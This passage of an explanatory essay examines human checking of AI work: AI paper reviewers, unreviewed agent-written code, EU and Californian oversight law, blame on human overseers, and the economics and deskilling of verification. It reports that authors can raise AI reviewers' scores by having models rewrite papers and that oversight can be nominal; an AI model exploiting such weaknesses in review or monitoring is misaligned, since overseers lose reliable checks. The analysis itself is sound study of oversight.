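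In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) tested a system that judges papers by having it predict whether the ICLR conference had accepted them. Its balanced accuracy was 69%, compared with 66% for human reviewers. Balanced accuracy averages the share of accepted papers that the reviewer would accept and the share of rejected papers that the reviewer would reject. The system also scored 66% on papers from 2025, which its model could not have seen in training. The human figure comes from different papers, which two groups of reviewers judged separately at another conference in 2021.

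The averages of 69% and 66% are similar, but the error rates behind them are very different. The table applies those error rates to 1,000 papers, 300 of which a conference would accept.

| | Human reviewers | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts, of the 300 acceptable papers | 144 | 249 |
| Accepts, of the 700 others | 119 | 315 |
| Accepts in total | 263 | 564 |

Used alone, the AI reviewer would accept more than twice as many papers as people would, and most of those would be papers the conference rejected. It might do better at choosing which papers people should read. If people read only the 564 papers it accepted, they would read 44% fewer papers but lose 51 of the 300 acceptable ones. Losing 51 might still be too many, since a rejection can harm a researcher's career. These figures also treat the conference's own decisions as correct, although the human error rates show how often two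 groups of reviewers disagree.

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), Baumann, Pei and colleagues argue that today's AI should not write reviews at all. They found that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. Asking several AI reviewers therefore adds less than asking several people with different views. Authors could also raise their scores without doing better science. When an AI model rewrote papers in response to an AI review, the AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points.

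The rewritten papers may have deserved some of that increase. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, caution that the same science could score higher because of either manipulation or clearer presentation. But they conclude that fixed tests can overstate the reliability of AI reviewers, because authors can learn what a reviewer rewards and adapt. An author can submit a paper to the same model a hundred times before the deadline, which is impossible with a human reviewer. The 69% figure comes from papers whose authors had little reason to write for that system, so it might fall if a conference adopted the system.

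Human reviewers often miss errors, though. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers deliberately put a flaw in a paper, and only one of 79 human reviews identified it. GPT-4 could find some flaws of this kind. At the 2026 conference of AAAI, an association for AI research, organisers provided AI reviews alongside human ones. According to Baumann and colleagues, participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including spotting technical errors, but also thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors themselves. The case for adding an AI reviewer to look for mistakes is therefore stronger than the case for letting one decide which papers to accept.

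### Shipping code that nobody has read

Some programmers have stopped reading code before they release it. In *Human PR Review Is Next*, Martin (2026) says he used to review code by hand but now starts from the rule "I will not read a line of this code". He admits this isn't safe and tries to build other protections.

Before his agents write anything, he sets up automated rules that block common faults such as duplicated code and meaningless tests. Several AI models then review each change. One is given only the change, another all the code, and a third only the specification, so they should be less likely to miss the same problems. The agents fix whatever the reviewers find and submit the work for another review.

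Martin writes the requirements himself and tries out the finished software as a user would. For a service that provides live American football scores, he would check whether the scores match the game, whether replies arrive within a fifth of a second and whether any passwords leak. The agents write automated tests for these requirements, and he doesn't read the tests line by line either.

He argues that bugs matter less now because agents can fix them quickly. In the earlier formula for the value of a check, quick repairs reduce L, the loss from a missed error. Suppose a review costs $40, one change in ten is faulty and the reviewer catches 60% of the faults. The review is then worth doing only if a missed fault costs more than about $670. A team can often keep the loss below that by releasing a change to a few users first, monitoring for errors and undoing the change if they appear.

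But monitoring works only for faults that the team can spot quickly and reverse, such as wrong football scores. Undoing a change that exposed customers' addresses does not make the addresses private again. A fault that occasionally refunds a customer twice may look like normal activity for months. Tests written in advance can miss such problems too, and every model that reads a flawed specification may accept the same flaw. Martin gives this as his reason for not handing over the requirements.

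Osmani objects to applying one answer to everyone. He thinks the right amount of review depends on what happens when the software breaks, how long the code will last and how many people need to understand it. A team that handles payments or personal data would therefore need more than tests. Martin accepts part of this objection and agrees that teams now need another way to share the knowledge that review used to spread.

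Osmani also cites figures from Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring engineering work. As teams went from low to high use of AI, the number of changes they merged without review rose by 31%, and incidents per pull request more than tripled. Faros has a commercial interest in such findings, and the figures don't show that missing reviews caused the incidents, since heavier use of AI could have caused both. The rise in incidents conflicts with the stable quality at the company He and colleagues studied, where AI reviewed most changes that people no longer looked at closely. The AI reviewers might explain the difference, but the two sources also measure different things.

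Many developers are already moving in Martin's direction. In the projects that *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined, a second person formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with AI-written code, and it was below 30% for people who run fleets of agents. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines fell by 64% for changes that used AI and 54% for the rest. The people running fleets may have read some of the code themselves, which these figures don't measure.

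Where no law or contract requires a person's approval, a team can test Martin's approach before relying on it. It could let AI approve changes for a few months while engineers read a random tenth of them before release. If the engineers found almost no serious faults that AI had missed, the team could safely read less. If they found several, the team could check whether the faults had anything in common, such as being in code that handles payments, and have a person keep reviewing changes of that kind.

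## Why a person is still required to sign

Even if AI caught every fault a human reviewer could, many firms would still need a person to approve its work, because a law, a contract or an insurer requires it. A customer can question or sue the person who signs, a licensing board can discipline her, and an insurer can cover her mistakes.

### What a signature is worth when it changes nothing

Suppose AI prepares the structural calculations for houses so reliably that an engineer's review never changes them. Each review costs the design firm $400, so by the earlier formula it is worth −$400. But the client's bank won't lend without an engineer's signature, and that signature is worth $1,000 to the firm. If A is the value of having someone answerable and c is the cost of the review, a review that adds no accuracy is worth A − c, or $600 here.

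This explains why the firm keeps the engineer, but not why she would read what she signs. If she signs after 15 minutes, the review costs $25, the firm gains $975, and the bank gets the same signature. She has a reason to read because, if a house cracks, a client who can prove she was careless can claim damages, and the licensing board can end her career. Those threats work only if someone discovers the error and can trace it to her. Insurance also weakens them by covering some of the damages, although insurers can make her pay the first part of each claim and raise her premiums afterwards.

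Insurance is valuable even if it prevents no errors. An insurer that collects premiums on thousands of houses can absorb a $300,000 repair that could ruin a homeowner.

A client can sue a company as well as an individual, and companies buy insurance, so liability alone does not require an individual to sign. A firm that profits from every approval may treat occasional damages as a running cost. An engineer who could lose her licence has a stronger reason to refuse when a manager presses her to sign. She can also explain later what she examined and why she accepted it. Both advantages depend on her having enough authority to refuse and enough time to examine the work.

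### What counts as involvement in law

In the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those for hiring, credit scoring and medicine, so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override any result and stop the system. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities.

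These duties make checking possible, but they don't set a minimum rate for catching errors. An overseer who could override the system but never did might still comply, unless a court interprets the word "effectively" as requiring more. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. An experiment would be needed to show whether people press a stop button when they should, because a checklist could confirm only that the system has one.

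Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply to the first high-risk systems in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed that to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and set August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market before those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement has no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines, so a firm can't avoid the rules by adding a reviewer.

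An older European rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must generally be able to give their own view, contest the result and have a human intervene.

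Under guidelines from Europe's data-protection authorities, a firm cannot escape the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces. For the review to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered a related way of avoiding Article 22. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score, it gave her only a broad outline and said its business customers made the actual decisions. The German court had found that a bank refused the loan in almost every case where the score was too low. The Court of Justice ruled that when a score "plays a determining role" in granting credit, producing the score is itself an automated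 decision. Such a score therefore falls under Article 22 even if a bank employee makes the final decision on the loan.

The test in the ruling is how strongly the lender relies on the score. That is a sensible way to find out where the decision is made, but a less reliable way to find out whether anyone is checking. An employee who studied every application and rightly agreed with the score each time would leave the same record as one who accepted every score without reading the application. A regulator could tell them apart by planting some wrong scores.

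Article 22 may change. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a revision that, according to the digital-rights network EDRi (2026), would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the first compromise text from the member states' governments appeared to drop that change. The governments agreed their position on the wider data-protection package in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The existing rules remain in force until the EU's institutions agree on a final text, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by the law firm NautaDutilh.

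California is more specific about who must decide. Under its Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025, a health insurer's software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. A doctor who signed a batch of denials without opening the files, as ProPublica reported of Cigna's doctors, could hardly have considered any of these. But the law sets no minimum time for each case. An insurer whose doctors opened every file for 30 seconds would be harder to catch, and the regulator would need to know how often the doctors disagreed with the software.

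### When oversight makes a bad system acceptable

All these rules depend on people being able to do the checking. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 policies and concludes that they assume people can. The experiments described earlier showed that reviewers often can't, and working conditions can make this worse. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports Green's comments on Google's automated blocking of Gmail accounts, where he pointed out that the people overseeing such systems have many cases and little time.

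Green also argues that an ineffective safeguard can be worse than none. Suppose a government agency wants to use an unreliable algorithm to detect benefit fraud. It can answer its critics by pointing to the official who makes each final decision. The public may then accept a system it would otherwise have rejected, and the agency has less reason to fix or abandon it. Article 22 can have the same effect, because an agency may escape the article's restrictions by adding an official who has little influence on the result.

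Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show before adopting it that officials make good decisions with it, and keep monitoring the results afterward. Gaube and colleagues similarly judge human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

Suppose the agency tests its system on 1,000 old claims whose correct outcomes it knows. Officials alone decide 800 correctly, the algorithm alone 850, and officials using the algorithm 830. Rules that only require an official to have the final say would allow the agency to have officials use the algorithm. Under Green's proposal, the agency would have to explain why it was paying officials to do this when the algorithm alone got 20 more claims right. It might be able to justify this if the officials prevented many wrongful refusals and caused a slightly larger number of wrongful payments, because the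 public might well prefer their mistakes to the algorithm's.

The test is hardest to run when nobody knows the right answer. An agency can establish whether a claimant's income was below a limit, but not whether a child would have been safe at home if social workers had not removed them. In such cases, the agency could only compare its officials' judgments with those of experts, who may disagree with one another.

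Defenders of human oversight can reply that a named decision-maker protects people even if she makes the first decision no more accurate. Someone refused a loan or a benefit has a person to appeal to, and a court has someone to question. The reply is strong, but the SCHUFA case shows that naming someone isn't enough. The bank made the final decision but generally could not have explained the score. SCHUFA could have explained it but maintained that it had made no decision. The Court avoided this gap by placing the duty to explain on the company that had the information. An official who hears appeals also needs to see the reasons for a decision and have the power to reverse it.

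Appeals also make better use of an official's time. In 50 hours, an official could spend three minutes on each of 1,000 decisions, or an hour on each of 50 appeals. People who appeal can also provide facts missing from the algorithm's data, such as that a payment on their bank statement was a loan from a relative. Appeals miss errors that nobody contests, though, so the agency would still need to check a random sample of the other decisions. The right to appeal is therefore a good reason to keep officials who can overturn the algorithm's decisions, but not to have them approve every decision first.

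### Blame without control

Green worries that oversight protects bad systems. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish is more concerned with what happens to the overseer. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology and the company responsible for it.

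The writer Cory Doctorow calls a person who is helped by a machine a "centaur", and a person who has to serve the machine a "reverse centaur". One of his examples of reverse centaurs comes from a hospital that dismisses most of its radiologists and keeps a few to check AI's readings, faster than anyone could do properly. If the AI misses a tumour, the radiologist who signed the report takes the blame.

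Such blame is unfair if the person lacked the time, information or power to prevent the error. In March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The case is a useful test because investigators examined both Vasquez and Uber. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

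The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, concluded that Vasquez had been looking at her phone and that her failure to watch the road was the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber for assessing the risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their tendency to become complacent. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash.

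Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family.

Elish's idea fits the criminal case fairly well, since Vasquez was convicted and Uber, which had designed her job, was not charged. But Vasquez could see the road and had a brake pedal, so she had a better chance to prevent the harm than Doctorow's radiologist. Uber also paid compensation, so Vasquez did not bear all the consequences.

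The law sometimes places more of the burden on the organisation. Police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after face-recognition software wrongly matched him to a picture of a shoplifter. Green describes a wrongful arrest of this kind for which the department disciplined officers. They had a fair chance to catch the error, because they could have looked for other evidence first. In a 2024 settlement, the city paid Williams $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based on face recognition alone, a change that disciplining officers would not have made by itself.

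These cases became public because someone died or sued, so they can't show how often reviewers are blamed for errors they could not have caught. They do show that a prosecutor, a civil court and an employer may each hold someone different responsible for the same error.

*EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, explains that if AI causes harm, it will matter how closely the person overseeing it followed the instructions. That is fair if the reviewer had time to follow them. Suppose a firm tells her to read every file, each file takes 15 minutes, and she receives 200 a day. She can read 32 in eight hours. If she signs all 200, the instruction becomes evidence against her for the 168 she did not read. She can fairly be held responsible for her signature only if she can send those files back unsigned without losing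 her job.

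## Who is able to check, and what checking is paid

A review is worth little unless the reviewer can recognise a fault, and that ability often takes years to develop. Catalini and colleagues expect AI output to grow much faster than the supply of people with this ability, and income to move towards those who can verify the work and take responsibility for it. But many translators already earn their living by correcting machine output, and their rates have fallen.

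### Two costs that move apart

The model compares two costs for every task in the economy. The first is the cost of having AI do task i:

c_A(i) = H_i / (K_C × (A + K_IP))

H_i is the task's complexity, or roughly how much someone would have to measure to do it correctly. K_C is computing power, A is public knowledge such as published research, and K_IP is knowledge that firms keep private, such as records of past failures. Doubling the computing power halves the cost.

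The second is the cost of verifying the result:

c_H(i) = w(S_nm) × t_fb(i) / S_nm

S_nm is the checker's accumulated experience, and w(S_nm) is the wage that someone with that experience can earn. The remaining symbol, t_fb(i), is the time it takes to find out whether the work is right. That may be milliseconds if a computer rejects a faulty program, or years if a fund makes a bad investment.

Suppose a novice needs four hours to check a piece of work, and checking time falls in proportion to experience. If the novice earns $50 an hour, the check costs $200. An expert with four times the experience needs one hour, so the check costs $150 if she earns $150 an hour and $250 if she earns $250. Experience makes checking cheaper only if pay rises more slowly than experience does.

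A firm automates a task when AI costs less than a worker. It pays for verification when the cost is below B, the most it is willing to spend on verification. The verifiable share, s_v, is the share of all tasks that meet both conditions.

The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. Catalini and colleagues expect it to widen, because firms can add computing power much faster than people can gain experience. But the gap doesn't show whether the two shares cover the same tasks. If AI can cheaply do 60 tasks out of 100 and people can afford to verify 60, but only 40 tasks are in both groups, the gap is zero and firms will still want to automate 20 tasks that they can't afford to check. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and locate the danger in tasks like those 20.

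A firm can profit from skipping a check even if doing so costs society more than it saves. Suppose a company sells AI-written maintenance plans for boilers. Checking a plan costs $100 and prevents an average loss of $150, but customers and their neighbours would bear $120 of that loss. The company gains $70 by not checking, while society as a whole loses $50. Catalini and colleagues call such output a "Trojan Horse" because it passes for useful work until the harm appears. The company would check if liability rules made it bear more than two-thirds of the loss.

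Like the software model described earlier, this one assumes that unverified AI work adds nothing useful, so it probably overstates what the economy loses when checking falls behind.

Catalini and colleagues base their forecast about income on the two costs. They expect pay to fall towards the cost of computing for any task whose result is easy to measure, however much training the task used to need, and to hold up where results are uncertain and someone has to be responsible for them. They expect doctors and engineers to earn their money by spot-checking and guaranteeing AI's work instead of doing the work themselves.

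Catalini and colleagues don't expect every checker to do well. AI learns from a reviewer's corrections to avoid the same mistakes, so she helps to automate her own job. They call this the "codifier's curse". An expert gains little by refusing, because a competitor will supply the corrections instead. The researchers also expect the best-paid experts to gather in a few large firms that can afford to cover losses. Murray reports that Catalini calls this business "liability as a service". Its profits could go mainly to the shareholders who put up the money.

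### Whether checking has to stay expensive

MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the research, describes the time a person needs to check AI's work as "fixed by biology". But in the formula, better tools can reduce t_fb by revealing a fault sooner, and Catalini and colleagues recommend investing in them.

Scientists have used AI to check claims they might otherwise have taken on trust. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 experts judged AI-written reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Some of the reviews criticized the papers' computer code, and one expert used Claude Code to check whether several of these criticisms were valid. Another expert commented that a human reviewer would not have opened the code, in which the AI had found a problem that, if real, would make the paper's core data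 wrong.

These comments show that how much effort checking takes depends on the available tools as well as on the expert's experience, but they don't show how much time the tools saved. One expert admitted not having verified a claim by going through the code by hand, and using AI to confirm another AI's criticism risks repeating its mistakes. Eastwood reports that the researchers behind the GitHub study also expect better AI to relieve the human bottlenecks they found.

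Part of the difficulty is that the formula combines the cost of checking with the cost of remaining liable. An engineer can recalculate the loads on a bridge in a few days, but a mistake may not show for 30 years. Catalini and colleagues count those years as a cost because the engineer remains responsible throughout. Software can shorten the recalculation but has much less effect on the 30 years of liability. An insurer can spread that risk over many bridges, which takes money and good records of past failures but little of the engineer's time. Human time therefore limits how many bridges engineers can check more than it limits how much risk the economy can carry.

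### Where the next reviewers come from

Junior employees have traditionally learned to judge work by doing simple versions of it. If AI takes over the simple work, firms save money now but may have fewer people able to check AI later. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". In their simplest version, experience changes at the rate

T_m + T_sim − d × S_nm

where T_m is the time people spend on routine work, T_sim is the time they spend on deliberate practice, and d is the rate at which experience fades. In the long run, the stock of experience settles at (T_m + T_sim)/d. If practice provides a fifth of the learning and routine work halves, experience eventually falls by 40% unless people triple the time they spend practising.

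There is some evidence that entry-level jobs are disappearing. Murray reports that Catalini and colleagues cite research in which the number of younger people working in jobs exposed to AI fell by about 16%. Higher interest rates or a correction after overhiring can also reduce junior hiring.

Even a permanent fall of that size would reduce the number of reviewers slowly. Suppose a profession has 1,000 reviewers, and each spends five years as a junior and then 20 as a reviewer. Every year 50 retire and 50 juniors replace them. If firms hire 16% fewer juniors, the number of reviewers stays the same for five years, then falls to 960 after ten years and 840 after 25. Growth in AI output will probably strain reviewers long before the shortage of juniors does. But the shortage is also slow to reverse, because a new junior needs five years to become a reviewer.

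The juniors firms do hire may also learn less. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this on 52 programmers, most with at least four years' experience. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

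The group with AI was not significantly faster and scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap that Shen and Tamkin report as 17%. The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, and narrowest on questions about reading code. That is a bad sign for review, which depends on finding errors. Programmers without AI ran into more errors while working and had to fix them, which probably taught them to diagnose errors.

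Results within the AI group depended heavily on how people used the assistant.

| Use of the AI assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
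| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Those who kept asking it to fix their code may have been struggling anyway. The quiz also came immediately after the tasks, so it didn't measure the effects of a year of working with AI. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because people can hand a task to an agent with less thought.

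Other randomised experiments have had mixed results on how using AI affects people's later unaided performance. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems, some with an assistant that would give the solution if they typed "answer?". Those who had used the assistant did worse and were less persistent once they had to work alone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), an overview of such research, describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to AI raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains when they no longer had it.

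AI can therefore help train reviewers if they use it to understand the work, but a firm might struggle to make them use it that way. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did, even after explicit warnings. A junior employee with a deadline has a stronger reason to let AI do the work than a volunteer in an experiment.

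Catalini and colleagues hope that AI-generated practice can replace the missing junior work. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports a small trial of this idea with 54 participants learning to program. Those who practised in a simulated scenario, where they could run and correct their code, learned more than those who used an AI teacher based on the same model and those who used an ordinary chatbot. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether such practice is as good as a junior job.

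Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that practice also has a limit, because if a computer can simulate a task perfectly, AI can probably learn to do it. The skills that people most need to practise may be the hardest to simulate. Firms could partly avoid this problem by training juniors on real work from their archives, including AI drafts whose faults were found later.

General training may still leave a firm short of reviewers, since people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews in the study of 655 firms. Firms may prefer those reviewers, so the figure doesn't prove that nobody else could do the job. An experienced engineer could also lose her familiarity with the code if agents rewrote it and she stopped reading it.

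### Whether experts lose the skill

Experts might lose their ability to find errors if AI usually finds them first. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the doctor looks.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before the introduction to 22.4% in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

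The study was observational, and the patients differed between the two periods. The later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, which makes the fall more surprising. But the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find. A busier schedule could have lowered detection without any loss of skill.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

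| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors while they had AI was statistically significant. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that neither group was clearly better or worse after the period with AI than before it. A small loss remains possible, since an experienced doctor's odds of finding a growth could have fallen by as much as 24%. The best estimate from Poland was a fall of 31%, though the two studies' margins of error overlap.

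The difference could also come from how the doctors worked. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some examinations, so they may have come to rely on it and noticed its absence on the other days. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If that explains the results, a hospital could limit the problem by having doctors work without AI for longer periods.

AI might even help beginners learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later examinations. But they studied only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference. Overall, the evidence that AI stops beginners from learning is stronger than the evidence that it makes experts forget, and both effects depend on how people use it.

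### What a check is worth and what it pays

A valuable check is not always well paid. In the earlier example of the building firm, checking a quote prevented an average loss of $115.50 when the AI was right 90% of the time, after allowing for the estimator's own mistakes. The firm could have paid her up to that amount, but it paid $40 and has no reason to offer more if another competent estimator would do the job for the same price. When the AI is right 99% of the time, the check prevents an average loss of only about $7, so estimators could not charge more than that even if they were very scarce.

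Checking therefore pays well only when errors are costly and few people can find them. As AI output grows, checkers become scarcer overall relative to the work, but the growth can also bring new people into checking, including those whose previous work AI has taken over.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2024) model firms in which less knowledgeable people try each problem first and pass the hard ones to more knowledgeable "solvers". If AI can work alone but can solve only the problems that ordinary workers can, the best of those workers become solvers. If it can also solve the problems that solvers handle, the weakest solvers move to routine work. The most knowledgeable people gain in both cases. Reviewers differ from these solvers because they have to find faults that nobody has flagged, but the model still gives a reason to think that pay will depend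 less on having a checking job than on being able to solve problems the AI can't.

Translation shows how review can become the job while pay falls. According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, many agencies no longer pay people to translate subtitles from scratch. They send freelancers a machine translation to correct, work the industry calls post-editing, and expect them to work much faster for a much lower rate. Post-editing is now common enough that *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025), a survey of Belgian language professionals, treats it as a separate service from both translation and revision.

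The European Language Industry Survey of 2024 was the first in its series to record an overall decline in both work and prices among independent language professionals. Its 919 freelance respondents, in 49 countries, often mentioned low rates and the shift to post-editing as sources of stress. A year later, fewer than half of the freelance translators surveyed considered their work a viable long-term career. People with falling incomes may be more likely to answer such a survey, but employment data also suggest weaker demand. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes estimated in 2025 that without machine translation, the United States would have gained about 28,000 more translation jobs between 2010 and 2023.

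A lower rate per word reduces hourly pay unless the translator works fast enough to make up the difference. Suppose a translator used to earn 10 cents a word and translate 300 words an hour, which made $30. If post-editing pays 5 cents a word, she needs to correct 600 words an hour to earn the same. If careful correction allows only 450, she earns $22.50 unless she starts to skim. The client often can't read one of the two languages, so it may not notice the skimming. Low pay can therefore reduce the detection rate, which also makes the check worth less to the client.

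Radiologists have done much better so far. In 2025, Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress magazine that American radiologists earned an average of about $520,000 a year, 48% more than in 2015. Most of that increase was inflation, but their pay at least kept up with prices while AI became good at reading many kinds of scan. American hospitals also offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025.

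Entry barriers partly explain why radiologists earn more than subtitle post-editors. Anyone who knows two languages can offer to post-edit subtitles, and freelancers in many countries can compete for the same job. An American radiologist needs a medical degree, years of hospital training and a licence, and the number of training places limits how many people can qualify each year.

Liability also affects what checkers are paid. A bad subtitle only annoys a viewer, so a streaming service can publish the machine's version with little risk if post-editing becomes too expensive. A missed tumour can kill a patient and lead to a lawsuit, so a hospital generally can't do without the doctor's signature and has less power to push down her pay.

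Checking is also easier for a translator than for a radiologist. A translator can compare a machine's sentence with the original in seconds, so an agency can easily argue that the work should cost less. A radiologist who wants to know what the AI overlooked has to search the whole scan, which may take nearly as long as reading it without AI.

Radiology is an imperfect comparison because most radiologists still read scans themselves and use AI for support. Their pay may have held up because doctors order more scans, and it could fall if regulators let AI clear low-risk scans without a radiologist. A better test would compare translators with one another. If barriers and liability protect pay, certified translators of court documents should have kept more of their earlier rates than subtitlers have.

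Software engineers are somewhere in between. They need no licence, but they have to know a firm's code to review it well, and that barrier gives experienced reviewers some power to ask for higher pay. They have less of this power than radiologists, who can read scans at any hospital that recognises their licence, because engineers who change firms have to learn a new body of code before they can review it well.
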